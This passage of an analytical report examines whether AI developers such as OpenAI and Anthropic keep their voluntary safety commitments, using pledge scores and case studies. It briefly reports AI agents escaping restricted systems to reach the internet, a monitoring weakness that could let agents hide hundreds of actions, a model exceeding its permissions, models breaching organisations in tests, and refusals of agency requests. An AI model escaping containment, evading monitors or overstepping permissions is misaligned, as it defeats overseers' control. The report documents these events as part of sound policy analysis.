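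The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI scored 40% or less. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Scores varied even more between pledges:

| Pledge | Average score | Something that affects the score |
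|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies make no such models and earned the points automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company describes what its models can do, which also helps to sell them |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | The wording is very vague, for example "protecting children" |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
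| Adversarial testing | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they tested for all the listed risks |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Some reward schemes did not clearly cover AI |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret |

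A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The study reports two average scores for the pledge to secure weights because its text gives Palantir no points for this pledge, while its detailed table gives it full marks. Palantir's overall score is 37% with no points for the pledge and 47% with full marks.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight pledges was a promise to publish anything, so a company could guard its model weights well, say nothing about it and score zero for that pledge. A company could also earn a point while acting against the pledge elsewhere. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show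 whether the pledges changed companies' conduct, because it isn't known what the companies would have done without them.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. One of the 30 points went mostly to forum members, but that explains only about 3 percentage points of the gap. The members include some of the world's largest companies, which can afford to document what they do, and all six signed the pledges in the first round.

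Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports so that each company controlled its own score. As a result, OpenAI could earn a point for advancing safety research while, according to people who knew its main safety team, it was refusing that team the computing power the company had promised.

Case studies can use evidence that a company did not choose to publish. For each case, it helps to ask what the company would have given up by keeping the commitment, who could see whether the company kept it, what the company did, and what else could explain its decision.

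### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, the month of the first White House pledges, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In Quek's terms, this was an instalment cost that OpenAI could stop paying. The cost was real because chips were scarce after ChatGPT's success, and any that went to the team could not serve customers or train the next model.

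Fortune (2024) reported the following May that OpenAI had never kept the promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team's total computing budget never came close to 20%. By then Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

The terms of the promise were unclear even inside the company. According to Quartz, one person said OpenAI had not settled whether the team would get 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. The first reading would give the team a total of 80% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the second would give it 20%. OpenAI later told US senators that it had promised the computing power to AI safety work in general. If so, we can't tell from the team's budget alone whether the company kept its promise.

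A later report suggests a large shortfall on any reading of the pledge in which the computing power was meant for the team. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, reports that the team received only 1% or 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. This could still be close to 5% of what OpenAI had in July 2023 if the total had since grown several times. But old chips do less work, and if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the computing power in later years, it would have had little reason to disband the team in the first year.

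Only people inside OpenAI could see the team's budget, and it took ten months for the shortfall to become public. Several anonymous sources gave Fortune the same account. Some may have been disappointed colleagues of the people who had just left, but Leike also complained under his own name about a lack of computing power. A company could have made this promise to attract researchers, never meaning to keep it, or made it sincerely before realising how badly its product teams would need the chips.

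The reversal did OpenAI some harm. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left the company after working on the safety of advanced AI, including co-founder John Schulman. Each may have had other reasons to leave, so their departures are only a rough measure of how much the broken promise harmed OpenAI.

### Adding an exit before it is needed

A company can also avoid a demanding commitment by changing it before having to meet it. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it added the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said that if it made such an adjustment, it would confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

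The reasoning behind the clause has some merit. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding a similar one protects few people and loses OpenAI customers. The objection is that the clause lets the least careful developer set the standard. If every developer had such a clause, one reckless release could permit all the others to lower their safeguards to just above the reckless developer's level, and each could still truthfully claim to be more careful than someone else.

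OpenAI gave up little by publishing the clause, which anyone could read. The clause may be poor evidence of restraint, but it may still be good evidence of candour, since a company that secretly expected to follow its rivals could have kept the stricter wording. In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the framework again, this time after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI bears this overhead for as long as it keeps the monitoring, but it could quietly cut back, so the figure will need checking again.

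### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's change was more surprising because the company had built much of its reputation on the rule it gave up. The original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not develop the necessary safeguards fast enough. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

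Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the new version that more than two years of use had taught it about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it was adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says that the way AI risks are governed should be "exportable", meaning that others should be able to adopt it. The company hoped that its example would help lead rivals and governments to similar rules. By its own assessment, which Mowshowitz relays in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the results were mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed frameworks, and California and New York wrote the idea into law, but governments generally moved slowly and experts still disagreed about how dangerous particular models were.

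Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one company achieves little while its rivals carry on. As an invented example, suppose four developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 7.8%. If one of them pauses, the total falls to about 5.9%, so even a unilateral pause does some good. But if that developer would otherwise have done safety research that its rivals relied on, and losing it raises each rival's risk to 2.7%, the total is about 7.9% and the pause has achieved nothing. Anthropic's case therefore depends on how much its presence at the frontier improves other companies' conduct. This is hard to measure, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high estimate.

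Critics objected to the loss of a fixed rule. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will instead decide case by case whether it finds its own arguments for a release reasonable. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. The change is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds.

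Part of the dispute is about what Anthropic had promised. It could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not accept similar ones. But some of its employees had told outsiders that the policy "tied the company to the mast", meaning that Anthropic could not give in to later temptation to abandon it. One Anthropic employee who defended the new version accepted that the company was responsible for giving this impression. If staff joined and critics held back because they believed the stronger promise, Anthropic gained benefits that the written policy did not justify.

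Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether a pause was close when the company changed the policy, so how much it avoided losing is uncertain. It did make the change openly. An opportunistic company might have kept the popular promise in public and broken it in secret, but so might a sincere company that had changed its mind. The change shows fairly clearly that the old rule could not bind Anthropic once its managers thought keeping it was a mistake.

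### Anthropic's refusal to lift its military limits

Two days after publishing the new policy, Anthropic refused to give up a different commitment. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States.

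According to Duffy's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Dario Amodei rejected the government's "best and final offer" on 26 February. Amodei said Anthropic still wanted to serve the department with the two safeguards in place, and would help it switch smoothly to another supplier if it preferred. President Trump then announced that the whole government would stop using the company's products. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and said that no military contractor could do any business with it. Duffy notes that this went well beyond what the relevant laws allow.

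The size of the sacrifice depends on what Anthropic expected. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts made up less than 1% of the company's annual revenue, according to its prospectus. A ban on dealing with military contractors was a much bigger threat, since they include Amazon and Google. Duffy thinks Amodei did not expect the ban. However, more than a week before the deadline, a defence official had told Axios that the department would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price", so the company at least had reason to expect retaliation.

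Unlike a promise about internal testing, this commitment had a hostile observer, the Pentagon, which knew exactly which terms Anthropic had refused and would have had good reason to publicise a retreat. Anthropic could also have ended the dispute at almost any time by giving way, so its continued refusal is new evidence of the kind instalment costs provide. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still complaining about its terms. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as asking who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

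Anthropic may have had less admirable reasons for refusing. Giving in might have upset employees and customers, and standing firm brought the company a great deal of favourable attention. Anthropic may also have thought the government was bluffing, or that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and would embarrass the company. These motives could have made refusing easier, but they don't explain very well why the company held out for nine months after the government showed it was serious. The refusal is probably the best evidence in recent years of an AI developer keeping a commitment at a substantial cost.

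This evidence concerns one commitment, though, and may not apply to others. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause and upheld the military limits in the same week, under the same managers. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic will keep a commitment only while the resulting losses stay below some limit. It could afford to lose some government business, whereas a long pause could have left it behind the other leading developers. Alternatively, its managers may have thought that the military limits still did some good and that the promise to pause no longer did. An outsider who sorted developers into sincere and opportunistic types would have trouble placing Anthropic based on that week.

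### What the courts have decided

The government formally designated Anthropic under two laws in March, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found the designation under this law unlawful. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the use of AI.

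The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

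The government argued that a military cannot depend on a product that may refuse to work. Steptoe reports that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that lives would be lost if the model refused during a mission, and the court found this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) questions the government's case, pointing out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The Pentagon also continued to use Claude in its war with Iran.

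The two courts disagreed about why the government penalised Anthropic. The California judge attributed the penalty to Anthropic's public criticism. If she was right, a company that refused the same terms quietly might have faced a much lighter penalty. The appeals court found no connection with the criticism and said the order followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. On that view, the government penalised the company for keeping its commitment.

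The ruling raises the expected cost of similar limits for every developer that wants to sell to the US military. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Officials' penalties can therefore discourage developers from keeping safety commitments as well as encourage them to. In the earlier condition $K < P + R$, a government that punishes a developer for keeping a commitment raises $K$, the cost of keeping it, and can continue to raise it.

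A permanent injunction now blocks one of the two designations contractors face, while the other remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

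OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon shortly after Anthropic's talks collapsed. It said it had secured all the safety terms Anthropic wanted and more, including a bar on using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Duffy observes that OpenAI can enforce these terms only by ending the contract if the government breaks them. Anthropic had just shown how much a company could lose by leaving, which gives OpenAI a new reason not to complain. The limits may still hold, but outsiders have little chance of seeing how the military uses OpenAI's models.

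### Pauses and a shelved model

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most important training. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as after release for a model that reaches that threshold, so an if-then commitment was close to taking effect. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. By OpenAI's own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it stopped training models intended for deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

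A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and using them internally. Stopping internal use probably made the pause harder on the company, because its researchers rely heavily on the models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October.

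The tests suggest that OpenAI was right to stop, but they also suggest reasons to stop that have little to do with its promises. A company whose models can escape its systems risks losing its secrets, and an experiment that a model can tamper with may produce useless results. A company that didn't care about its promises would want to fix those problems too. It would also worry about legal liability, since continuing to train after a known escape would make the next accident look much more foreseeable.

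Outsiders could not confirm either pause, because OpenAI's agreements with embedded evaluators came later. They also had to rely on OpenAI's claim that it was safe to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, an awkward disclosure that a more secretive company might have avoided.

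Withholding a finished product is usually more expensive than stopping work for eleven days. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions. The Seoul commitments called for this sort of decision. Outsiders would probably not have known if OpenAI had relaxed the tests and released the model.

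Holding the model back may cost OpenAI less than it seems. Businesses would hesitate to give their passwords and files to a model that exceeds its instructions, and another public accident after the Hugging Face attack could have been disastrous for the company. It is also unclear how long OpenAI will withhold the model, or whether it will release a repaired version under another name. A delay of a few months would still cost money, but much less than abandoning the work.

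Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the tests were badly configured. Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), says the company halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Six months earlier, it had withdrawn its general promise to pause, so a company may pause without such a promise, just as it may break one. But this pause covered only part of Anthropic's training, and either caution or the need to repair the test systems could explain it equally well.

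### Why these cases are hard to interpret

A pause after a public accident is weak evidence of sincerity because most companies would pause, sincere or not. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer is sincere. A sincere developer would stop training after a well-known accident 95% of the time, and an opportunist, fearing lawsuits and angry customers, would do so 80% of the time. Seeing the pause raises the outsider's estimate only from 40% to 44%. Now suppose the accident was still secret, and a sincere developer would pause 60% of the time and an opportunist 5% of the time. If the outsider later learns of that pause from a reliable witness, the estimate rises from 40% to 89%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an embedded evaluator's report of an unpublicised pause would be stronger evidence than several announcements.

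The known cases are also not a random sample. Suppose developers face 100 expensive commitments and keep 80 of them. If disgruntled employees reveal 10 of the 20 breaches, and only 4 of the kept commitments attract attention, then 10 of the 14 known cases are breaches and the industry looks much less reliable than it is. If companies instead publicise 40 of the commitments they kept and only 2 breaches leak out, then 2 of the 42 known cases are breaches and the same industry looks more reliable than it is. Both kinds of selection probably affect the cases above. The computing promise came to light because people talked to reporters, while OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of their own pauses.

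Most of the cases also involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more than most developers and attract more scrutiny, so their lapses are easier to find. A comparison of broken promises would make a developer that never made a specific promise look better than it should.

It is even harder to establish how much a reversal hurts a developer. Audience costs could be lost staff, customers or political goodwill. Researchers could count resignations or cancelled contracts, but they seldom know how many there would have been without the reversal. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when it retreated from its promise, so researchers can't look for a fall in the share price, as Barnett and King did for chemical companies after an accident.

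Anthropic's stock market debut makes such a test possible in future, but its first week shows how hard the test will be. The shares went on sale at $83, peaked at $115.10 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. They had fallen to around $87.63 before the market opened the next morning, when Michael repeated on television that the company was a supply chain risk. Some commentators linked the fall to his remarks, although the shares had already lost about 16% from their peak before he spoke and investors had known about the dispute for months.

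Anthropic seems to think that reputation matters. The risks it lists for investors include its dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's personal reputation, according to the headline of *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). But companies list almost every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. If breaking a safety commitment does a developer little harm in practice, its rivals will notice, and the next promise will be less believable, whoever makes it.

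| Case | Cost of keeping the commitment or holding back | Who could see | What the company did | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power, 2023 | Scarce chips | The team and senior managers | Reportedly gave the team far less | Unclear terms, or a plan to count other safety work |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Lost sales if a rival releases a risky model first | Anyone can read the clause, but OpenAI judges the conditions | Gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards | Candour about what it would do anyway |
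| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Possibly its place among the leading developers | Everyone could see the change, but not how close a pause was | Removed the promise | A sincere belief that pausing alone does little good |
| Anthropic's limits on military use, 2026 | A $200 million contract and some business with military contractors | The Pentagon, and then the public | Kept the limits and went to court | Favourable publicity, loyalty of staff, or a misjudged bluff |
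| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Weeks of training and, in September, internal use of its best models | Mainly OpenAI | Stopped, made repairs and resumed | Legal risk, public pressure and the need to protect its own systems |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Revenue from a planned release | Mainly OpenAI | Shelved the release | An unreliable product and fear of another accident |
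| Anthropic's pause of riskier training, 2026 | Several weeks of some training | Mainly Anthropic | Stopped part of its training | Repairs to its test systems and public pressure |
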